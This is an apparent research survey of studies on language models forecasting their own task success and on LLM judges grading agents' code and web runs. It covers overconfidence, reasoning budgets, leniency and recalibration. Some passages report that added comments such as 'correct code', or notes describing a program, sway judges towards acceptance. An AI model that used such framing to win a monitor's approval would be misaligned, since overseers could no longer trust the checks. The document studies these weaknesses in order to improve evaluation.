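In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on how well models forecast their own success on programming tasks. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. In the prompt, they told the model not to solve the task, warned it that overestimating itself could lead to a very costly mistake, and asked it to reply with only a percentage. The same model then attempted each task separately.

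Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Most discriminated between successes and failures better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.5. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but most of them had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

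The second experiment added consequences and experience. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier contracts and results throughout. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and they used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

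$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining contracts at random. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted nearly every contract at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, and its mean forecast fell only a little. Under the formula, its profit could only have risen if it turned down more unsolvable contracts than solvable ones. It must therefore have had some ability to distinguish the two from the start, but didn't benefit from it until it became more selective.

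The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. Each model accepted a contract when its forecast was above some threshold and declined it otherwise, so the poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high. Even on the ninth contract, every model's mean forecast was above the true success rate of 50%.

Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in both experiments. On a short task, a reasoning model can write and check the whole program in its chain of thought before stating a probability. It would then be assessing a finished attempt rather than forecasting one. Switching reasoning off prevents this, but it also means that neither experiment can show whether reasoning improves the forecast.

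### Forecasts after every tool call

The third experiment used tasks too long for a model to finish in one chain of thought. Agents worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, and again after submitting its patch, the agent estimated its chance of resolving the issue. The agent was told in its prompt that it would be evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on its success at the tasks.

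Barkan and colleagues tested ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. The four that used reasoning did about as well as the others or worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination. These were o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, with a budget of 4,096 tokens for each Sonnet model. All ten configurations were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

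Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising on the failed tasks, so the gap closed again. Several Sonnet models regained some discrimination on the final question, which was about the submitted patch.

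Most comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models in this experiment are hard to interpret because the models also differ in age, size and training. The clearest comparison is GPT-5.1, which Barkan and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning. Its AUROC rose significantly over the course of the work only when it ran without reasoning.

This is still weak evidence that reasoning made the forecasts worse. A significant change and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. The reasoning setting also affected the work, so the two versions of GPT-5.1 were forecasting the results of different patches. A test of how reasoning affects judges would have to give both versions the same patches.

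The Sonnet models' confidence rose, whereas the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study usually lost confidence as they read further into an agent's run. Kaddour and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model read the record, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Chat models' extra confidence in their own output could explain part of the contrast, but the models and tasks differed too, and neither study tried both arrangements. In both studies, seeing more of the work changed the forecasts considerably without reliably improving discrimination.

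### Reasoning about factual questions

The strongest evidence that reasoning improves stated probabilities comes from question answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from six datasets and put its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

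Greater accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct answered 71.8% of questions correctly, and a reasoning model built on the same base answered 72.7%. The ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.042, while the AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, so the main gain here was in calibration. On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had a higher AUROC, 0.721 against 0.643.

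Qwen3 should provide the best comparison in the study because its thinking mode can be turned on or off, but its published results with thinking on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. In a test that avoids this problem, Yoon and colleagues showed three examples of a reasoning model at work to models that had not been trained to reason. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy hardly changed.

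To find out which part of the reasoning matters, the team edited the chains of thought of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it for a new answer and confidence level after each edit.

| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, harder set | AUROC, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
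| Without words of doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without the alternatives and backtracking, only the steps that supported the final answer remained. Calibration was then about as bad as with no reasoning, although discrimination was still better. One would expect this if a model can use reasoning to build a case for an answer. The passage in which the model assessed its own confidence made little difference. The result suggests that a judge of patches would benefit more from considering how the patch might fail than from reflecting on how sure it is.

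These gains may not carry over to harder material. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the reasoning models' AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59. Their Brier scores were between 0.28 and 0.39, all worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. These results resemble those for judges of agents' patches.

Training for correct answers doesn't by itself produce better forecasts either. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small models rewarded only for correct answers. For Qwen2.5VL-7B, average accuracy on three sets of text questions rose from 54.9% to 65.3%, but the AUROC of its confidence stayed at 0.55 and its ECE fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose by 5 points, but ECE worsened from 0.28 to 0.38. The models' small size may be part of the reason, since Yoon and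 colleagues found that the calibration benefit of reasoning grew with model size. The training may also not have led them to consider alternatives the way the larger reasoning models do.

### Choosing between two programs

Reasoning models are clearly better at picking the correct program from a pair. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao and colleagues built on, tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition problems. In the code-writing task, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were right in 82% and 79% of pairs. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length, was right in 58%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, was right in 71% and beat judges almost nine times its size.

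Many of the reasoning models were also newer, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The two most closely matched models are Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both derive from the Qwen2.5 family. The reasoning model was right in 67% of the code-writing pairs, against 59% for the other model. It did better by 19 points on easy pairs and 15 points on medium ones, but it did 5 points worse on hard pairs, where its 37% was well below guessing.

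That last figure does not prove that reasoning misled the judge. Jiang and colleagues defined hard pairs as those that many of the top judges got wrong. Most of the top judges were reasoning models, so the hard pairs tend to be ones that many reasoning models get wrong.

Studies with closer controls also find that reasoning improves accuracy. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same judges and finds the largest gains on material that itself requires reasoning, and smaller gains for larger models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that giving non-reasoning judges examples, scoring guides or reference answers did not make them as accurate as reasoning judges.

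A forecast of success, however, concerns one piece of work at a time. Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models rate each program separately from 1 to 5. In roughly half of the pairs, the correct and incorrect programs got the same rating. Counting each tie as half a correct answer, as the AUROC does, gives the models scores from 0.45 to 0.69. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored lowest, although it had picked the correct program in 67% of direct comparisons. A judge that can tell which of two programs is better may therefore be of little use when it sees only one.

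### When reasoning narrows the judgement

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how a chain of thought changes the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible answers. Their judges rated responses on a scale from 1 to 9, either directly or after a brief explanation. The team calculated the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, rather than recording only the printed rating. For example, a judge that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 7 and 0.4 to a rating of 4 has a mean rating of 5.8.

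These probabilities were always less spread out after a chain of thought. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on one collection fell from 0.103 to 0.039. When it had to name the better of two responses, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so it was almost certain of its choice after writing its explanation.

Much of the lost spread had been useful. In 30 of 40 comparisons that used mean ratings, judges identified the better response more accurately without a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3% of the time without one and 72.7% with one, but for GPT-4o the difference was less than a percentage point. However, smaller judges needed a chain of thought when asked to name the better response outright.

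This study used short explanations and judges that were not reasoning models, and it relied on people's preferences between texts to decide which response was better. The result applies most directly to methods that read a forecast from token probabilities. After a chain of thought, the probability of YES mainly reflects whether the chain has already concluded yes. A judge that reasons first should therefore either state its forecast as a number or reason several times so that its conclusions can vary.

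### Larger budgets for the same judge

Testing one judge at different reasoning budgets isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) did this for 200 gradings of mathematical proofs. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and in 84% of cases it agreed with the reference grades on whether the proof passed. At the high setting it used about 10,400 tokens, cost four times as much and again agreed in 84% of cases. Ten of its decisions changed, but the corrections and new errors cancelled out. With only 200 gradings, the test could have missed a real difference of two or three percentage points.

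On a different sample, agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. This differs from Gemini's result, possibly because more reasoning helps only up to a point that Gemini had already passed at its default setting. Both results measure agreement with pass-or-fail grades, so they don't show whether calibration changed.

Models may also not reason more when given a larger token budget. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the available tokens. Experiments that report the budget but not the tokens used can therefore be misleading.

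Forcing a model to keep reasoning can make its answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment that added "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. Past about 7,000 tokens, further thinking changed more correct answers to incorrect ones than the reverse, and this point came sooner on easier problems. Yoon and colleagues used the same method and found no reliable improvement in calibration.

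*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that a larger reasoning budget can increase overconfidence even when it raises accuracy. For example, if extra reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% and its confidence from 80% to 90%, its overconfidence grows from 20 points to 25. So the accuracy results for judges are not enough to determine whether their forecasts improve.

### Judges that investigate

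Wang and colleagues used their benchmark of deliberately altered programs to compare a judge that scores code in a single pass with a system that can make up to 20 tool calls before several judges discuss the score. The system was better at telling working code from broken code because it could run the programs. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of yes-or-no decisions that is zero for guessing, was 17% higher with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 21% higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

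With tools, however, DeepSeek's scores were further from the correct ones. Leaving out programs written for an unrelated task, the correct scores averaged 2.94 out of 5, while DeepSeek's averaged 2.36 in a single pass and 1.58 with tools. Its ranking of the programs got closer to the correct one, with the correlation rising from 0.40 to 0.49. Gemini's average also fell slightly, and its ranking did not improve.

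Telling judges to search for bugs also lowered their forecasts in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, but there it improved calibration. Both results would make sense if investigating usually makes judges more critical, because the forecasts started too high in that study and too low in the one by Wang and colleagues.

The benchmark also included some programs that had nothing to do with the task they were supposed to solve. Most judges recognised these easily, with coefficients above 75%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 managed only 46%. Wang and colleagues call this an over-thinking trap and suggest that DeepSeek's long chains of thought led it to see potential in useless code. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not run DeepSeek with shorter chains, but it agrees with the finding that extra thinking does harm sooner on easier problems.

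Zhao and colleagues found that additions to a prompt, including a chain-of-thought cue that tells the judge to reason, could sway their judges. These additions often helped when they favoured the correct program but did serious damage when they favoured the other one.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the type of task. A reasoning model can often answer a trivia question or solve a competition problem in its chain of thought, then compare its solution with the one it has to judge. Jiang and colleagues instruct the judge to write its own answer first. Barkan and colleagues had to prevent this, because the model would have been attempting the task instead of forecasting the outcome. The method works well for judging finished work, but only if the judge can solve the task. A judge cannot easily write its own patch for a large project,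 and any patch it did write might differ from the agent's without showing which of the two would pass the hidden tests.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. For judges of code, reasoning most clearly improves how accurately they choose between two options. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration and usually discrimination, but they studied models' confidence in their own answers. Neither result contradicts the finding that reasoning agents forecast long tasks no better than other agents.

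Task type cannot explain why GPT-5.1's discrimination improved during the work only when its reasoning was off, since both versions faced the same tasks. It is also unclear why the Sonnet agents became more confident as they worked while the judges that read other runs became less confident. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether more reasoning improves the forecast, which would use the same patches and judge throughout, vary only the amount of reasoning, and compare the stated probabilities with the results of hidden tests.

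## Why are judges optimistic about fluent but wrong work?

Judges accept failed work at a higher rate than they reject successful work, and their worst errors seem to involve work that is coherent but misses a requirement. A judge can reason at length about a faulty patch and still approve it. In Shen and colleagues' review of Django patches, the models often described the defect and then decided that it did not matter.

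Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, measured the first part on about 1,300 agent runs on websites and desktop computers. The judges saw each task with a sequence of screenshots and actions, and labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. The team counted partial successes as failures and compared the labels with the results of checking scripts. All 14 model configurations erred towards acceptance, accepting 22% to 66% of the failed runs and rejecting 4% to 20% of the successful ones. Each percentage is a share of its own group, so the asymmetry does not arise merely because most of the runs failed.

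The evidence for the second part is weaker, because it comes mainly from people reading individual errors. In one of Andrade and colleagues' cases, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, opened the first result and put it in the cart. The judge approved the run, although the agent never sorted by price or checked out.

### Six possible explanations

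| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The judge assumes that too many tasks succeed | Forecasts are too high even before the work exists |
| It lacks the deciding information | It catches faults that are visible in the material it has |
| It takes polish for correctness | Tidier code gets better verdicts, even if it works no better |
| It trusts the agent's account | Leniency disappears when the account is removed |
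| It looks for evidence that the work is right | It does better if it sets its criteria before seeing the work |
| It favours text like its own | It is most lenient towards its own model's work |

Several of these could be true at once, so a failed prediction tells us more than a successful one.

### An assumed success rate

Kaddour and colleagues' judges overestimated the chance of success by a wide margin before any patch existed, and by a similar or smaller margin afterwards. A polished patch therefore cannot have caused the initial optimism, although it may have kept the forecasts high when a close reading should have lowered them.

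Experience corrects the assumption only partly, since the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment were still too optimistic after seeing eight results.

Judges do not all make the same assumption, however. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages and gave judges one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each, with all comments removed. An unbiased judge would accept about half of these programs. In Python, GPT-4o accepted 61% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 58%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 42% and Llama 3.1 70B 33%. Two judges can therefore err in opposite directions on the same work. These are older models judging short programs, so the figures are weak evidence of how strict current judges are with agents' patches.

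### Missing information

Sometimes the deciding fact really is out of reach, as when a hidden test requires something that the task description never mentions.

But judges also approve work with visible faults. The clearest examples come from *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in existing code. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each completion from 0 to 10, and three experienced annotators independently scored a sample of 450. The judge's score differed from the annotators' average by more than two points in 50 cases, and the team reviewed all 50.

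The judge's score was too high in 31 of the 50 cases. In 19 of those, the code was well formed and fit the code around it but contained a subtle logical error, such as an off-by-one boundary or a reference to the wrong variable. In the other 12, the model had added functions or checks that nobody asked for, which the judge rewarded as helpful but the annotators penalised.

The judge had enough information to recognise the 19 errors, since the annotators recognised them from surrounding code that the judge also had, but it failed to work out what the code would do. The judge could not run the code, as Kumarappan and colleagues point out, and that may have mattered.

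The split between 31 scores that were too high and 19 that were too low is weak evidence of leniency. If large errors in the two directions were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The review is more useful for identifying the kind of error.

In an extreme case from Andrade and colleagues, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's run supported, even though the lack of information was itself a reason to withhold approval.

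### Names, clutter and polish

Making code harder to read tended to make judges more lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if they accepted code because it looked polished. Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in each program with random strings of 24 letters, which doesn't change what the program does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then accepted 31% of the wrong Python programs, up from 19%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48%, up from 37%. Both also accepted more of the correct programs. Across all the judges and languages, about 80% of the changes were towards acceptance.

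Adding unused code had a similar effect, but only in large amounts. A single function had no consistent effect. With eight unused functions, which made the programs five to six times as long, Gemini accepted 53% of wrong programs, up from 37%, and 89% of correct ones, up from 80%.

Random names and clutter would not make code look better to most people. Judges may instead accept code unless they find a fault, and these changes may make faults harder to find. Fluent work would also benefit, because it contains few obvious faults. Moon and colleagues did not test this idea, and one of their results counts against it, because one-letter names are also uninformative but made Gemini slightly stricter.

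Descriptions of an answer can sway a judge even when the answer stays the same. Zhao and colleagues gave judges pairs of programs with notes describing them, for example saying that the first was a refined revision and the second the original draft. They ran every pair in both orders, so the favourable note was attached to the correct program half the time. The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how the notes affected Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on code-writing pairs.

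| Note about the first program | First program chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 46% | 71% |
| A refined revision | 56% | 71% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 55% | 72% |
| Detailed step-by-step reasoning | 52% | 72% |
| Follows a standard expert handbook | 50% | 72% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 47% | 71% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 39% | 69% |

The favourable notes changed which programs the judge chose but hardly changed how often it was right, because they helped about as often as they hurt. The judge was also less likely to choose answers described as long, so it did not simply equate effort with quality. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen model, apparently this one, gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, so the percentages may not represent all the pairs.

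Judges can also detect a pattern in code but misjudge whether it is good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated whole codebases from 1 to 5. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its idiomatic style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another codebase caught every error and silently discarded it. The judge detected this and praised it as defensive.

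Telling the judge to be less generous did not help. After Wahi tightened the score definitions, the judge exactly matched the reference score for 44% of 54 codebases, compared with 46% before. Rules that capped the score for memory leaks only brought the rate of exact matches back to 46%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one engineer's field report and a model produced most of the reference scores, but it is consistent with the Django reviews.

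### The agent's own account

Agents usually describe their work as they go and say at the end that it is finished. Moon and colleagues tested a very short claim of this kind by putting the comment "correct code" at the top of each program. The table shows the share of Python programs accepted before and after the comment was added.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | AUROC of verdicts |
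|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 37% → 49% | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 37% → 48% | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 19% → 35% | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 17% → 42% | 0.66 → 0.71 |

The paper does not report AUROCs, but they can be calculated from the acceptance rates. All four judges accepted more of both the correct and the wrong programs, and their ability to tell the two apart changed little. The two strict judges became slightly more accurate overall because the comment offset their strictness.

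Comments can also make judges harsher. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 24 percentage points when a comment described the wrong task. Comments in which the author claimed to be new to coding also lowered acceptance, while claims of expertise had little effect on most judges. These judges seem to give too much weight to statements about the code, whether favourable or not.

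Judges can be lenient even without an agent's account of its work. Andrade and colleagues left out the text that the agents had written and still found leniency in every model. Kaddour and colleagues gave judges only the task, the finished patch and the project, and these judges were also far too optimistic. None of these experiments showed judges the same run with and without the agent's narration, so it is unknown how much a full explanation adds to the leniency. It could have a larger effect than a two-word comment because it gives reasons, or a smaller one because it gives the judge more to check.

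### Criteria set in advance

If a judge looks for evidence that the work is right, it should do better when it describes what success requires before it sees the work. Andrade and colleagues tested this in two steps. The judge first received only the task and the opening screenshot, and described what a successful run should involve. It then received the full run along with this description, and assessed the run.

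| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | AUROC of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% | 0.68 → 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 56% → 46% | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% | 0.82 → 0.86 |

The AUROCs rose because acceptance rates fell much more for failed runs than for successful ones. By contrast, when Kaddour and colleagues told GPT to look for bugs, it only became stricter, rejecting more runs of both kinds without separating them better.

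The two-step procedure gave the judges no new facts about the run, so missing information cannot explain the errors it removed. The models could state the right requirements but often failed to apply them when judging the work. Giving a judge written criteria helped less than the two-step procedure did. On the website tasks, a judge rejected 47% of the failed runs with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 53% when its prompt included criteria that people had written for the benchmark, and 71% under the two-step procedure.

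Judges would produce these results if they looked for evidence that a run had succeeded, and Andrade and colleagues found that judges wrote reasons to justify flawed runs. But losing track of a requirement while reading a long run would produce the same results. Writing the requirements down first would help in both cases.

Some of the judges' remaining strictness was arguably justified. The checking scripts passed some runs in which the agent bought the first item listed without confirming that it was the cheapest. Judges using the two-step procedure rejected such runs, and these rejections counted as errors.

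### Text like the judge's own

Kaddour and colleagues' check of 25 patches found little evidence of self-preference, since both judges preferred GPT's patches. In Andrade and colleagues' website runs, the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but judges from other model families were lenient too. Over all the runs, GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick accepted more failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These judges also saw actions and screenshots instead of the agent's prose, so they had little of its style to recognise.

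Zhao and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-4B that one program came from its own model family changed its accuracy by less than three points on every task, whichever program was correct. Their experiment could not detect whether a model favours code written the way it writes when it isn't told where the code came from. The random variable names are some evidence against such a preference, because they made the code less like anything a model would write and still raised acceptance.

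Chat models have extra confidence in their own output, so self-preference may still make them more optimistic when they forecast their own success. But it cannot be the main cause of leniency, because GPT-4o was also lenient towards programs that people had written.

### Strict judges and generous rubrics

Of the 19 DevBench scores that were too low, 13 were for tasks translating between code and documentation, where the judge penalised short but accurate comments for leaving out optional details. The other six were for correct code in an unusual or compact style. A preference for conventional presentation could explain these errors and some of the lenient ones, because it would raise scores for conventional code with a hidden fault and lower them for correct code that looks odd.

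Some apparent leniency comes from the question the judge had to answer. Kumarappan and colleagues asked the judge to score code completions for relevance and helpfulness, not for whether the code would work. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average score, 9.22 out of 10, although only 32% of its completions passed the tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.11, and 44% of its completions passed. A completion can be relevant and helpful and still fail a test, so these scores are not failed forecasts. Mistral's C# completions averaged 9.26 but never passed and had no measurable similarity to the reference solutions, which looks like a fault in the experiment. The judge and the tests may not have received the same text.

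The answers a judge can choose from also affect how optimistic it is. Andrade and colleagues found that a judge rejected 47% of failed website runs when it could choose "partial success", but only 36% when it had to choose between success and failure. Work that meets most of its requirements is hard to classify as either, and the judge often called it a success.

Overconfidence in a verdict is also different from leniency. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one and to state their confidence. GPT-4o was right in 50% of cases, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, and even DeepSeek-R1, among the best calibrated, had an ECE of 0.12. As with Kev-9B's choices between programs, this overconfidence does not make the judges lenient, because it pushes individual forecasts towards 0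 or 1 without necessarily raising their average. The average becomes too high when the judge also accepts too much work.

### Do human reviewers make the same mistakes?

In both studies that compared people and models on the same code, people caught faults that the models missed. The DevBench annotators noticed the 19 logical errors, and Wahi's expert recognised the memory leak. The DevBench judge and annotators usually agreed, though, with a rank correlation of 0.81 over the 450 completions.

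Neither comparison could reveal leniency in people, because both used human scores as the standard. If the annotators and the judge all missed a bug, they agreed, and the case never entered the review. The DevBench team also averaged three people's scores, which removes some individual mistakes, and compared the result with a single judge. A fair comparison would measure people and models against the same test results.

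METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests, so expert reviewers can be strict. But METR did not ask language models to review the same patches, and Moon and colleagues did not use human reviewers. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found uninformative names harder to understand, which suggests that random names would not make people favor the code. Whether a comment such as "correct code" would sway a hurried reviewer is untested. The evidence shows that people can catch errors that judges miss, but it does not show that only models have this bias.

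### Which explanations remain

Judges are lenient even without self-preference or trust in the agent's account, so neither is needed to explain their leniency, though a favourable comment can increase it. Missing information explains some wrong approvals, but not those where the fault was visible or the judge had described it. The best explanation for optimism before the work begins is that judges assume too high a success rate.

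The causes of optimism about finished work are harder to separate. A judge that seeks confirmation, one that accepts whatever it cannot fault and one that loses track of the requirements would all approve coherent work with a missing piece, and all three would benefit from setting criteria first. Judges may also keep their original assumption about the success rate after reading the patch. To measure how much this contributes, researchers could tell some judges the true base rate and compare their forecasts with those of uninformed judges for the same patches. If the excess optimism disappeared for failing and passing patches alike, the assumption would be the main cause. If informed judges still gave high forecasts to coherent failures in particular, the cause would be how they read the work.

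## How far can training and recalibration correct the forecasts?

If judges are optimistic mainly because they assume that most work succeeds, a record of past results should be enough to correct their forecasts. If they mistake coherent but faulty work for good work, the record can correct only their average forecast. They would still give a faulty patch and a good one the same chance of success, and only better information or further training could help them tell the two apart.

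### Recalibration on past outcomes

Platt scaling, the S-shaped curve that Kaddour and colleagues used to correct GPT's forecasts, is a common way to use such a record. Roughly, its constant *b* moves all the forecasts up or down, and *a* widens or narrows the gaps between them. The invented judge in the worked example forecast 0.9 for patches with a pass rate of 0.35, and 0.4 for patches with a pass rate of 0.225. Fitting the curve to that record gives *a* = 1.24 and *b* = −1.73. The same curve would turn a forecast of 0.7, which this judge never made, into 0.30.

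The curve is monotone as long as *a* is positive. It keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC.

Raghu and colleagues recalibrated forecasts from 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, with an agent built on Google's Gemma 4 31B. The agent gave its confidence at every step, nearly always as about 90%, 95% or 100%. The team scored each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. The raw forecasts scored 5.66 points below a constant forecast of the base rate. After Platt scaling, they scored 0.008 points above it, while the AUROC changed by 0.010, well within the noise.

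The agent must often have stated 100% before a failure, because even a forecast of 95% loses only 3 points when the task fails. A forecast of exactly 100% would lose infinitely many points, so the size of the gap depends on where the researchers capped the forecasts. It matters more that the recalibrated forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate, because this means the agent's confidence contained almost no information about whether it would succeed.

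Temperature scaling, which Lee and colleagues used on Kev-9B, also can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it, because it only pulls forecasts towards 50%. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied it to an agent working on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They used the average token probability in the agent's last step as its confidence. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.686 to 0.436, which is still very poor. The Brier scores imply that the agent succeeded on only about 10% of the questions, so even a forecast of 50% would have been 40 points too high. Platt scaling could have moved the forecasts below 50% because it also has the constant *b*.

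### When the base rate changes

A correction fitted to past work assumes that new work resembles it. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good work and 40% of bad work. If a share π of the work is good, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi)}$$

When half the work is good, 69% of the work the judge approves is good. On harder work, where only a tenth is good, that figure falls to 20%, even though the judge is just as able to distinguish good work from bad. The table shows what happens if someone recalibrates the judge on the easier work, so that approval means a 69% chance that the work is good and rejection means a 14% chance, and then uses those forecasts on the harder work.

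| | Half the work is good | A tenth is good |
|---|---|---|
| Approved work that is good | 69% | 20% |
| Rejected work that is good | 14% | 2% |
| AUROC of the verdicts | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score of the forecasts 69% and 14% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The recalibrated judge goes from clearly better than a constant forecast to more than twice as bad.

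This failure is easy to repair if one knows the new base rate. An approval multiplies the odds that work is good by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.25 to 1 (69%), and odds of 1 to 9 become 2.25 to 9 (20%). In Platt scaling, the repair changes *b* but not *a*. About a hundred recent outcomes would give a usable estimate of the base rate.

The repair fails if the judge's approval rates of 90% and 40% also change. Harder tasks may produce subtler faults, and the judge may then approve more than 40% of the bad work. In practice, the approval rates and the agent's success rate probably change together, since a new agent or project also brings different mistakes.

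### Training with a scoring rule

Recalibration leaves the model alone and changes its numbers. Reinforcement learning changes the model, by making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely in future. To train a model to forecast, one can let it state a confidence *c*, observe the outcome *Y* (1 for success, 0 for failure) and pay it

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward is 1 minus the Brier penalty, so its expected value is highest when the forecast *c* equals the true chance of success, *p*. If *p* is 0.3, the average reward is 0.79 for a forecast of 0.3, 0.70 for a forecast of 0, and 0.43 for a forecast of 0.9. The model doesn't need access to *p*, because among tasks it can't distinguish, the average reward is highest when it forecasts the share that succeed. It can get a higher reward if it learns to distinguish them, so this kind of training could improve discrimination as well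 as calibration.

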